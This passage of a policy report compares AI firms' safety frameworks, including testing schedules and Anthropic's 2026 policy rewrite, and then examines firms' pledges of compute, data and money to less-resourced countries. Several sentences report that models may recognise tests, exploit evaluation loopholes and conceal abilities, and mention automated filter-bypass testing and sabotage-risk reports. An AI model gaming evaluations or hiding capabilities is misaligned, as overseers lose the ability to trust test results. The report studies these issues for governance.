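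Nine frameworks describe when the firm tests its models, but only those of Anthropic, Microsoft and Naver set a fixed interval. The table shows seven of the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

| Firm | When it tests | What makes it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold | No deployment until safeguards have proved effective |
| Microsoft | During and after the main training, before release, then at least every six months | Pauses development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk |
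| Google DeepMind | For the first outside release, then when a version has meaningful new abilities | Goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| OpenAI | For each frontier model it plans to release, and for much more capable internal agents | Halts development at a "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Meta | On an early version, with further tests if the results are worrying | Stops development if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and it cannot reduce the risk |
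| Amazon | During training, before release and before major updates | No release without adequate safeguards; no rule on halting development |
| xAI | No stated schedule | No release if the model fails numerical limits on two tests |

Naver's second trigger, a sixfold increase, is useful only if there is a sudden leap. At the current growth rate of the largest training runs, an increase that large takes more than a year, so the three-month test would always come first.

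xAI's limits are the easiest to check because they are numbers. Its model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time would therefore pass. Most other firms use words such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently", which could mean something much stricter or much looser, and the firm itself decides which. At OpenAI the final decision belongs to the chief executive or a person the chief executive names, who may accept any risk that remains.

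Smaller developers have lighter rules. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised to run a full set of danger tests, but only after its models passed 50% on a public coding benchmark. G42 presumes a model safe if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another firm's model that testers have already found below the danger threshold. This saves a small firm a lot of work, but it relies on the earlier tests being right.

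### How outsiders grade risk management

Two nonprofits grade AI firms. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade firms in six areas, including safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers were in the D range. SaferAI compares what firms have published with standard risk-management practice in other industries. In July 2025, it rated Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%.

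SaferAI and the Index both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest but give no firm a high rating. SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Index placed it well behind. The Index also counts conduct outside the framework, such as how a firm handles present-day harms, so a firm with a decent framework can still score badly. Each rating depends on what firms publish and how the graders weigh it, and both organisations campaign for stricter rules. Neither edition covers Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which would be hard to grade because it weakened the promises but improved the reporting.

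### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, promises delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it:

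- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

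Most likely, several firms will be close together and at least one of them will be careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in this case, though it would "strongly consider" a pause. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promises to maintain or improve them. Except in the two narrow cases, then, it replaced a general promise to pause with dated goals and periodic reports.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

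Anthropic's main reason for the change is that it cannot control the overall risk alone. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research on the best models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reports. Anthropic also found the thresholds much less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these tests don't prove that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Finally, one company may be unable to implement the safeguards planned for later levels, and the strictest security standard would probably require help from a government.

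Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. A decision that month shows how much the policy left to judgment. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the company decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating junior research work, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursues goals of its own. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised at an earlier launch.

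The critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable, but they object that people relied on it. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. He argues that a firm has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes and that his writing on the idea had generally discussed escape clauses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that what remains is "no commitments, only statements of intent", though he credits the company with announcing the change before it needed to break the promise.

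Mowshowitz goes too far, because the new policy contains several firm procedural promises with deadlines. But he is mostly right about the decision to stop. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, because they value the new reports and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other firms will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

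Future commitments could require firms to announce amendments a set time in advance. Anthropic publishes a new version of its commitments on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. A notice period of, say, 90 days before any weakening would let customers, employees and governments object while the old rule still applied. An exception for emergencies would be reasonable if the firm had to explain it publicly.

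### The new dates, and the record so far

Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and its riskiest internal ones. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes an analysis outside this schedule. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish one from when it determines that the risks are greater, so a slow internal assessment postpones the deadline.

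The company also publishes goals with target dates, which it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records how the first ones turned out:

| Goal | First target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
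| List what a highly isolated research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Check systematically that training follows Claude's constitution, the document on how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
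| Find ways around its own filters better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

Few AI firms have such a detailed public record of meeting or missing dates. Anthropic met five of the seven goals on or near the target date, moved one with ten days to go, and retired one, partly unmet, 18 days after its date. For the last goal in the table, the company's automated system matched or beat the best human submission on all 24 combinations of question and filter. It took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the bounty programme.

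Other goals were easier. Anthropic could have met the first one by assigning a few people to a single project. It also sets the goals and grades the results itself. On the constitution, it stopped routine checks of its training data because they had found nothing that existing reviews missed. This may be a sensible use of staff, but outsiders can't tell. Still, without target dates, outsiders wouldn't have known that the company had moved or dropped anything.

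A calendar date also stays the same if the danger arrives early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's systems could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", but the roadmap's broadest security goal isn't due until 1 July 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such systems exist, but a dated goal doesn't require the company to wait for the security work if that work is late.

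### How much can change between two reports

If a measure of capability doubles every D months and a firm reports every R months, the measure grows between two reports by a factor of

2^(R/D).

A common measure is the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete reliably, counted in the time a human would need. According to Bengio and colleagues, this rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in the year to early 2026. Tripling takes about 1.58 doublings, so the doubling time, D, was at most 12 ÷ 1.58, or 7.6 months. The half-hour figure is long out of date, but the formula uses only the rate. METR's measurements of models released since 2024 suggest a faster doubling time of around four months.

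| Months between reports | Growth if D = 7.6 | Growth if D = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 | 3 times | 8 times |

A yearly review is clearly too slow for the models themselves, though it may be enough for the list of risks. Between the six-month updates in the European code of practice, the measure would grow 1.7 to 2.8 times. Anthropic's reports may describe the situation 30 days before publication, so just before the next report appears, a reader could be relying on information seven months old. At the faster rate, the measure would have grown 3.4 times in that period.

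If a regulator wants at most 50% growth between reports, the same formula gives an interval of D × log₂(1.5), or 0.58 × D. That is about four and a half months at the slower rate and ten weeks at the faster one. A rule could therefore set the interval as a fraction of the latest measured doubling time, and a body outside the firms could update it once a year.

The results are averages. Capability jumps when a firm finishes a new model, and a big jump may come the day after a report, so periodic reports need an extra trigger for new models, like the one Anthropic has. Danger also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to task length. A model that handles tasks 2.8 times as long might pose no new danger, or it might have crossed a critical threshold.

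### Fixed dates or capability triggers?

The best evidence that frequent deadlines can make testing worse comes from Anthropic's first year under its policy. It had promised full tests every three months and finished one round three days late. Some of the tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic concluded that the schedule had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and extended the interval to six months. The company had an obvious interest in a longer interval, but its explanation is more believable because it published the faults in its own tests. The drawback of the longer interval is that it allows more growth between tests, 2.8 times instead of 1.7 at the faster rate in the table.

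Capability triggers avoid pointless testing, but they depend on tests that firms mostly design themselves and that models may recognise as tests. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A commitment tied to a date does not solve this problem, but it takes effect even if a model conceals an ability.

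A firm can also change the trigger. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026. One part of the definition now requires progress at double the normal rate. If models normally become nine times better in a year by a combined measure of compute and efficiency, double the rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors keep overall progress constant. The company has reasons for these changes and admits that the threshold is difficult to define, but a firm could have passed an earlier version of such a threshold and be below the current one.

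A sensible commitment would set dates for reporting and conditions for use and release. Company X, for example, plans to finish training on 31 August 2027, start internal use on 15 September and release its model on 1 December. Suppose that a test on 8 September suggests the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the necessary filters will not be ready until 20 December. Company X still publishes the report due on 15 September, but it limits internal use to a small, monitored team and delays the release until 20 December at the earliest. If some tests are unfinished when a report is due, Company X lists them and gives a new date. It cannot release the model until those tests are done, so it gains nothing by rushing them to meet the reporting deadline.

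A deadline could also cover unclear test results. If Company X could not rule out a dangerous ability within, say, 30 days of the first worrying test, it would have to treat the model as having that ability. In 2025 several firms did this without a deadline, releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Under this rule, some harmless models would get strict filters, which would sometimes block legitimate biologists. A firm could reduce this problem by giving verified researchers separate access.

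## What could firms contribute to less-resourced countries?

Firms can offer computing time or chips, models, language data and tests, training, help for regulators, and money. Microsoft and Google have announced by far the largest sums, but most of that money pays for data centres and other infrastructure that the companies will use to sell services. They donate much less, and the headline totals don't show how much.

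### What states have asked for

The United Nations General Assembly adopted two relevant texts in 2024. Resolution 78/311, which China proposed, concerns international cooperation on AI capacity-building, meaning support that leaves a country better able to build, adapt, test or regulate AI itself. The first two objectives of the other text, the Global Digital Compact, are to close digital divides and widen inclusion in the digital economy. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations to states, although Camelli and de Mooij write that Resolution 78/311 "directly mandates" cooperation on capacity-building. Neither text obliges a firm to deliver anything.

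Delegations from 163 countries returned to the subject at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs concluded that AI holds promise if countries build "capacity, not access alone", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Free chatbot accounts would give a health ministry access, for example, but capacity would mean that its own staff could test the chatbot in Amharic, adapt it to local treatment guidelines, and switch to another if the price doubled.

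Organisations and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, IT-Online reports. The joint pledges that AI firms have made since 2023 are mostly about disclosure and risk, so they do little for capacity-building. South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). Civil society groups wanted support to cover institutions and human rights as well as technology, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*.

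The UN Dialogue cannot negotiate binding duties, and the United States, where most of the firms in question are based, stayed outside it or on its margins. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) say this absence is impossible to ignore. They want the next session, in New York in May 2027, to move towards obligations for frontier developers and governments.

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University, have outlined what an agreement on support might contain. Their "AI Infrastructure Access Framework" would finance regional infrastructure, give researchers and testers access to compute, and create open datasets in many languages. It would also support AI services that work by text message where connections are poor, and include a voluntary trust fund. The outline does not specify the sums, the dates or the firms' share. It mentions "engaging with private providers",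 which firms could do without committing any resources.

AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), issued by business groups in Geneva, contains seven requests to governments on matters such as energy, data access, skills and compatible rules. The request for better energy systems is reasonable, but the statement contains no tasks for firms. The groups say that business is already investing and "stands ready" to continue, but they don't name a sum, a number of people or a date, although a joint statement is perhaps the wrong place for one company's figures.

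### How the promises could read

The table gives one possible wording for each form of support, with invented numbers. Each promise would still need evidence and a consequence for failure.

| Form | What Company X could promise |
|---|---|
| Computing time | One million H100-hours a year from 2028 to 2032 for public universities and laboratories in countries without chips fit for training. Unused hours carry over for a year. |
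| Local hardware | 500 chips running by 30 June 2028 at a site that a group of public universities owns, with repairs and electricity for five years. |
| Models | Within 12 months after each major release, a downloadable model that runs on a single chip, under a licence that Company X cannot revoke. For hosted models, 24 months' notice before a public service loses access. |
| Data and tests | By 31 December 2029, 100 hours of transcribed speech and 2,000 safety questions in each of ten languages that the partner countries choose. Native speakers write the questions, and anyone may use the results. |
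| People | Pay for 100 three-year posts for engineers and model testers at public institutions, with 50 people in post by 30 September 2028 and the rest a year later. |
| Regulators | From 1 January 2028, 30 days of access to each major model before release for a regional testing body, and the salaries of ten testers whom that body hires. |
| Money | $10 million every 31 March from 2028 to 2032, for a fund that the recipient countries control. |

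A million H100-hours is about 114 chips running all year. At 40% of peak speed, that is enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, or to run many smaller experiments. The chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about 35 minutes. For many researchers, though, it would be a big change. About 95% of the members of Zindi, a network of African data scientists, work on laptops without AI chips or on Google's Colab cloud service, according to Brainstorm. But the donor can stop providing computing time, and a laboratory that has built its tools around one company's cloud may then have to pay for access or rebuild them. A five-year term gives the laboratory time to finish a project and find another supplier.

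Chips installed in the country are a longer-lasting form of support. Their owner decides who uses them, and sensitive data such as medical records does not have to leave the country. The owner still depends on the manufacturer for spare parts, software and the next generation of chips.

The best-known African project of this kind is a purchase of Nvidia chips by Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. Cassava plans to install 12,000 of them in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* (2026) reports that the company expects to need at most $720 million. That is up to $60,000 a chip, including the supporting infrastructure. The first chips were due to run in South Africa by June 2025, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to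 boost African AI capacity* (2025). In November 2025, Masiyiwa said that Cassava had bought all 12,000 and was installing the first of them near Cape Town, which would get 3,000.

A year later, the Cape Town site had more than 2,000 GPUs (Bannier, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). Cassava was also seeking up to $1 billion, mostly to buy Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources (Popa, 2026, *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*). "Bought" may have meant "ordered". Either way, a commitment should count chips that are running.

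Access to a hosted model is the quickest form of help because the user needs only an internet connection. But the company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, so the table includes a notice period. A university that downloads open weights can keep the file, run it offline and adapt it, and the company can't take it back. *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026), by two Microsoft executives, reports that the company's researchers have adapted open-weight models to Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, and built speech recognition that can run on mobile devices for six Kenyan languages. The recipient would still depend on the developer for better versions unless it has the chips and staff to improve the model itself.

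Of the contributions firms could make, language data probably leaves countries least dependent on the donor, because anyone can use an open dataset to train or test any company's model. Microsoft is helping to extend AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with a pilot set of 7,000 prompts in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. Japan and South Korea are not short of AI resources, so the promise in the table, unlike the New Delhi pledge, lets the partner countries choose the languages. Smith and Crampton also warn that machine-translated tests fail when a local expression changes the meaning of a question. Using native speakers costs more, but a test is of little use if it misses terms such as the local word for a poison.

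Training is the easiest support to announce in large numbers. Microsoft trained 5.6 million people in India in 2025 and aims to give 20 million Indians "essential AI skills" by 2030. This helps workers who need to use AI, but it doesn't produce people who can test a model or run a cluster. Short courses may also teach mainly the firm's own products. A smaller number of paid posts at local institutions would build more capacity. Some of the people hired will leave for better salaries abroad, but if the posts belong to the institution, it can at least replace them.

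Regulators need people and access more than equipment. With both people and access, a regional testing body could find out before release whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Hausa. Aneja and Gupta would also give governments practical tools, such as procurement standards and incident reporting systems. Procurement may be the quickest route, since a ministry buying an AI service can put disclosure duties into the contract without waiting for a new law. However, a regulator whose staff are paid by a developer may hesitate to criticise that developer. In the table, the regional body chooses the testers, but Company X could still threaten not to renew its funding. Pooling payments from several firms would reduce that risk.

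Money is the most flexible support because a country can spend it on whatever it lacks, including electricity, salaries or a competitor's product. That may be why firms like to give credits for their own services instead. Money is also easy to check, because a bank transfer has a date and an amount, whereas a firm that gives credits sets their stated value itself. However, the recipient depends on the firm to renew its funding. A laboratory can't hire permanent staff on a grant that may end next year, so five smaller payments with fixed dates could be more useful to it than one large payment.

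### What the largest pledges count

| Firm | Sum and period | What it covers | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $50 billion by the end of the decade (February 2026) | Data centres, training, donations, discounts and language work in the Global South | More than $10 billion in the last fiscal year before the pledge |
| Google | $15 billion | Infrastructure in India, including an AI hub in Visakhapatnam | Work on the hub was under way in February 2026 |
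| Google | $1 billion over five years (October 2021) | Connectivity, investments in start-ups and other projects in Africa | Target passed by July 2026, according to Google |
| Anthropic, with the Gates Foundation | $200 million over four years (May 2026) | Health, education and economic mobility, partly in the United States | First education tools promised for 2026 |
| OpenAI, with the Gates Foundation | $50 million (January 2026) | Funding and technology for 1,000 African clinics | Nothing yet at the time of the announcement |
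| Nvidia | No sum of its own in the Cassava deal | Chips that Cassava buys for five African countries | More than 2,000 of 12,000 chips at the Cape Town site |

Smith and Crampton accurately wrote that Microsoft was "on pace" to invest the $50 billion. In its last fiscal year, the company had spent more than $8 billion on data centres serving the Global South and more than $2 billion on grants, donated technology, training and discounts. At that rate it would spend $50 billion in five years, so it can keep the promise without increasing its annual spending. Smith and Crampton gave no start date for the total, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much remains.

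About four-fifths of that year's spending went into data centres. Microsoft did not actually spend all of the other $2 billion, because that figure includes discounts on list prices, which may cost a software company very little.

Deccan Herald (2026) reports that the $50 billion includes $17.5 billion that Microsoft had already announced for India. Google's $15 billion, which Pichai mentioned at the same summit (*No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, 2026), is also for India. India's many users and programmers make it a sensible place to invest, but it already has at least five computing hubs by the count that Camelli and de Mooij cite. A firm could keep a promise to "the Global South" without spending anything in Chad or Laos. A commitment meant for the least equipped countries needs a minimum share for those that have no AI compute.

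Microsoft promised to help 20 million people "in and beyond the Global South" earn AI credentials by 2028, and later set a target of training 20 million in India by 2030, so the same person in India might count towards both. The Indian target requires training at most 4 million people a year from 2026, fewer than the company says it trained there in 2025. Microsoft's record on connectivity is better. It aimed to extend internet access to 100 million people in Africa and reports reaching 117 million by November 2025, working with Cassava and other partners. That figure may include people who now have a connection available but can't afford it.

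Google's African pledge is the clearest case of a dated funding commitment that a firm says it has met. In *Our $1 billion investment in Africa's digital transformation*, Pichai promised $1 billion over five years. Reuters' *Google has exceeded $1 billion Africa investment target* (2026) reports that the company announced it had passed the total, about three months early. The categories were broad, however. A subsea cable, a stake in a start-up and a grant to a university are all investments in Africa, but Google expects a return on the first two.

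The two programmes with the Gates Foundation are far smaller and closer to gifts. Anthropic describes its own as a way to extend AI's benefits where "markets alone will not". The foundation provides grants, while Anthropic provides usage credits and the time of its technical staff (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic will therefore pay only part of the $200 million, and its cost also depends on whether it values the credits at list price. OpenAI's programme (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026) comes to $50,000 a clinic if it divides the money evenly. That could buy a good deal of equipment and training, but it could also go to software that a clinic without reliable electricity can't use.

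### A dataset that arrived and a data centre that did not

In 2021 Google began funding WAXAL, a collection of recorded speech in African languages. Speech matters because many people who could use an AI service for health or farming advice would rather talk than type, and some can't read. Developers had neglected these languages partly for lack of recordings with matching text.

African institutions collected most of the data. According to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana together led the work for 13 languages, and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan organisation, led it for five more. Other partners made studio-quality recordings that developers can use to build synthetic voices. The partners own the data they collected, and anyone may use it under a permissive licence.

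Google Research's *WAXAL* describes a first release that covers 27 languages with more than 100 million speakers and contains about 1,846 hours of transcribed speech and more than 565 hours of high-quality recordings. The transcribed part averages 68 hours per language. Collection took more than three years, so a firm that promised a similar dataset within 12 months would probably have to accept lower quality.

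WAXAL is a good model for a commitment because outsiders can count the languages and hours of recordings, local institutions gained experience as well as data, and the dataset will remain if Google stops supporting the project. Google can train its own products on the recordings, which seems fair because its competitors and any start-up in Kampala can do the same. Counting hours doesn't show whether speech recognition in these languages has improved. That would need a separate test.

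The data centre in Kenya was a much bigger project. President William Ruto announced it during a state visit to Washington in May 2024. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, would lead construction at Olkaria in the Rift Valley, and Microsoft would run a new East African region of its Azure cloud there. Geothermal plants would supply the power. The first phase was to have about 100 megawatts and start in 2026, and the site might later grow to a gigawatt.

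By May 2026, Microsoft and G42's $1 billion data center project in Kenya had stalled. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the companies had asked Kenya to guarantee to buy a fixed amount of computing capacity every year. The talks broke down after the government offered less than they wanted. Ruto gave a different reason, saying that Kenya "would need to switch off half the country" to power the site. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) described the project as unlikely to go ahead.

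The power figures support Ruto only for the final stage. Thubron reports in *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center* that Kenya's record peak demand is 2,444 megawatts and its installed capacity is 3,000 to 3,200. The final stage would need a gigawatt, which is about 41% of the peak and more than the spare capacity. The first phase would need about 4% of the peak, or a tenth of what the Olkaria plants generate. That would be a burden but not an impossible one, so the dispute over payments was probably the bigger obstacle to starting.

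A company that spends $1 billion on a building reasonably wants to know that somebody will use it. But a guarantee would have left Kenya's taxpayers paying for unused capacity if demand grew slowly, or overpaying if computing became cheaper. A guarantee that shrank as private customers arrived, or a smaller first phase, would have split the risk between the company and Kenya.

Kenyan officials deny that the project is dead. John Tanui, a senior official at the information ministry, told Bloomberg that talks continued and that the scale "still requires some structuring". Philip Thigo, the technology envoy, said Ruto had been pointing to a national energy problem, not announcing a cancellation. The parties were also discussing a 60-megawatt site with a local developer, EcoCloud. In September 2026 Microsoft appointed a government relations specialist to lead its East African business. *Microsoft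 Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described the project as Microsoft's "most stalled African project".

The 2024 announcement had a start date but left open who would guarantee demand and where all the power would come from. A better commitment would have set a deadline for settling those two questions before the start date, perhaps six months after the announcement, and included a smaller version to fall back on.

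### Does support mainly create customers?

Companies gain from much of the support they offer less-resourced countries. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) describes OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and offer their citizens local versions of ChatGPT. Axios notes that expansion abroad is one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. Aneja and Gupta question the assumption that more access to AI is desirable. They ask which companies and investors gain when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and whether AI works in development projects at all.

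Smith and Crampton reply, convincingly, that poorer countries need enormous sums for data centres, connections and electricity, and that it is hard to imagine meeting the need without foreign investment. A company with paying customers in Nairobi also has a reason to stay there, which a donor may not have. Profit is a good reason not to count the whole investment as a contribution, though it is no reason to reject the investment. Firms could separately report gifts, discounts, and investments on which they expect a return. They must already distinguish most of these in their accounts.

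Each country should decide for itself whether AI is worth having, and it needs its own experts to do so. A health ministry with free accounts still needs testers, even if only two good ones, to identify and reject a diagnostic chatbot that fails in the local language. This is a strong reason to fund regulators and testers, even if one shares Aneja and Gupta's doubts about the technology.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

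A data centre in Africa can still rely on foreign companies at every layer. Cassava, an African company, gets its chips from Nvidia and announced in October 2026 that it was also offering Nvidia's Nemotron models. Ziaad Suleman, its head for South Africa and Botswana, says that customers will always own their data, but that doesn't help them much if the chip supplier changes its prices or the supplier's government blocks a shipment.

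Egypt wants several suppliers. Vodafone Egypt and Cassava have launched the country's first "AI factory", which rents out Nvidia chips to public bodies and businesses, and the government is seeking other infrastructure partners (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). A separate data centre project with Cassava, Vodafone Business and the Egyptian firm Elsewedy Electric is to start with 20 megawatts within three years. The communications ministry expects it to bring up to $1 billion in foreign investment and about 200 direct jobs. The government evidently thinks the project's benefits justify some dependence, although 200 jobs is not many for $1 billion.

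Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) defends a similar approach, which it calls "managed interdependence". Most countries can't build every layer themselves, so they should find out where they depend on others, spread the risk among suppliers and insist on common standards. India takes this approach by concentrating on public services in its 22 languages instead of trying to replace every foreign component.

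This advice is realistic for India or Egypt, which companies compete to serve, but a small country may have only one offer. The terms of exit then matter more than the choice of supplier. The country needs the right to export its data and adapted models in a common format, long notice before a service ends, and ownership of donated hardware. A firm that intends to stay gives up little by agreeing to these terms, so a refusal would suggest that it may not intend to stay.

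### Export controls and security

A firm that promises chips for 30 June 2028 might then fail to get an export licence. This risk is smaller than it might seem, at least for countries on good terms with Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, but he also presented American technology as a route to "strategic autonomy" for other countries. The US government now has a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models, with several public agencies to help finance the sales.

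The sales can come with political conditions. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi company, G42 agreed to end its Chinese investments and remove Chinese-made equipment from its systems. If the US government or a supplier asked the same of a recipient country, the demand would conflict with the strategy of using many suppliers. Governments should know about such conditions before they sign.

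The firm could commit to applying for the licence by a set date, with the delivery deadline moving back while officials decide. If they refuse, the firm would provide remote computing time of equal value within, say, six months. Remote access is easier to reconcile with security concerns because the chips stay in a known place and the provider can cut off a user who breaks the rules. That control also leaves the recipient more dependent on the provider.

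Security also limits which models a firm can share. Nobody can recall open weights, so a firm would be reckless to meet a deadline by publishing a model that can help a novice build a weapon. The promise in the table avoids this because it requires only a small model that runs on one chip, but it should still depend on safety tests. Giving a regional testing body access to a model before release risks leaks, but its staff can test the model through a monitored connection without receiving the weights.

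These limits shouldn't excuse firms from contributing in other ways. Firms can provide a speech dataset in Wolof, pay a tester in Dakar or transfer money without sharing a dangerous model or needing an export licence for chips.

### Power and staff

Large data centres can overwhelm a small grid, but smaller ones can still be useful. Boyd Chislett, who heads Cassava's data centre business, estimates that 40,000 chips would need more than 100 megawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. At that rate, the 500 chips in the table would need about 1.25 megawatts, or 0.05% of Kenya's peak demand. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), which uses the Olkaria project as a case study, reports that experts prefer smaller sites. These cost more per chip to run, but a university could have one working before a gigawatt campus had its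 transmission line.

Cassava's full Cape Town site is also evidence of demand. The company says it filled sooner than expected. Yet Cassava has no confirmed opening date for its next South African site, in Johannesburg, because money and capacity are short. South Africa is one of the continent's richest markets, so a full data centre there doesn't show that one in Malawi would fill. Nor does it show that students can afford the service, and Suleman calls affordability the thing "we have to get right".

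Finding staff takes longer than installing chips, and chips lose value every month they stand idle, so firms should start training engineers before they deliver hardware. Company X could fill the first posts a year before the hardware arrives and let those engineers practise on donated computing time. It would then deliver the hardware within 90 days of the site having power and a trained team. If it had not delivered by a set final date, it would have to offer the same value in another form, so that a country with a slow electricity company would not be left with nothing.

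## How large should the contribution be, and how could it be divided?

The United Nations has asked for $3 billion to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, and the largest developers could afford to supply it. One per cent of the computing power that the five developers in Epoch AI's table were using at the end of 2025 would be worth about $1 billion a year. But the fund that would receive the money is still a proposal, and there is no agreed formula for dividing the cost among firms.

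### Four ways to set the sum

A firm can choose its own sum, or accept a formula based on its revenue, computing power or profits. The table applies each method to Company X, which here has a million H100 chips and revenue of $50 billion a year. The rates for revenue and compute are only examples. The last row uses the windfall clause, a proposal for giving away part of extremely large profits.

| Method | What Company X owes each year | Who pays most | An easy way to pay less |
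|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sum | Whatever it announces | Firms that want goodwill | Count discounts and old projects at full price |
| 0.1% of revenue | $50 million | Firms with large sales, even if they lose money | Book AI sales under another product or company |
| 1% of compute | 87.6 million chip-hours, worth about $175 million | Firms with many chips, whatever they earn | Give the oldest chips or the quietest hours |
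| Windfall clause | Nothing | A firm whose profits are a visible part of the world economy | Split into several companies |

A voluntary sum is the quickest to arrange, but nothing requires it to grow with the firm. If Company X promised $50 million a year and its revenue then doubled, the company could keep its promise while contributing half the share of revenue it did before.

A contribution set as a share of revenue grows automatically as revenue grows, but the rules must define which revenue counts. When Google's search engine answers a question with AI and shows an advertisement beside the answer, Google could record the income as advertising revenue rather than AI revenue. Basing the contribution on all of a firm's revenue prevents this, but also makes the firm pay on sales unrelated to AI.

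The compute figure comes from a short calculation. One per cent of a million chips is 10,000 chips, nearly as many as Cassava plans to install in five African countries. Running all year, they provide

10,000 × 8,760 hours = 87.6 million chip-hours.

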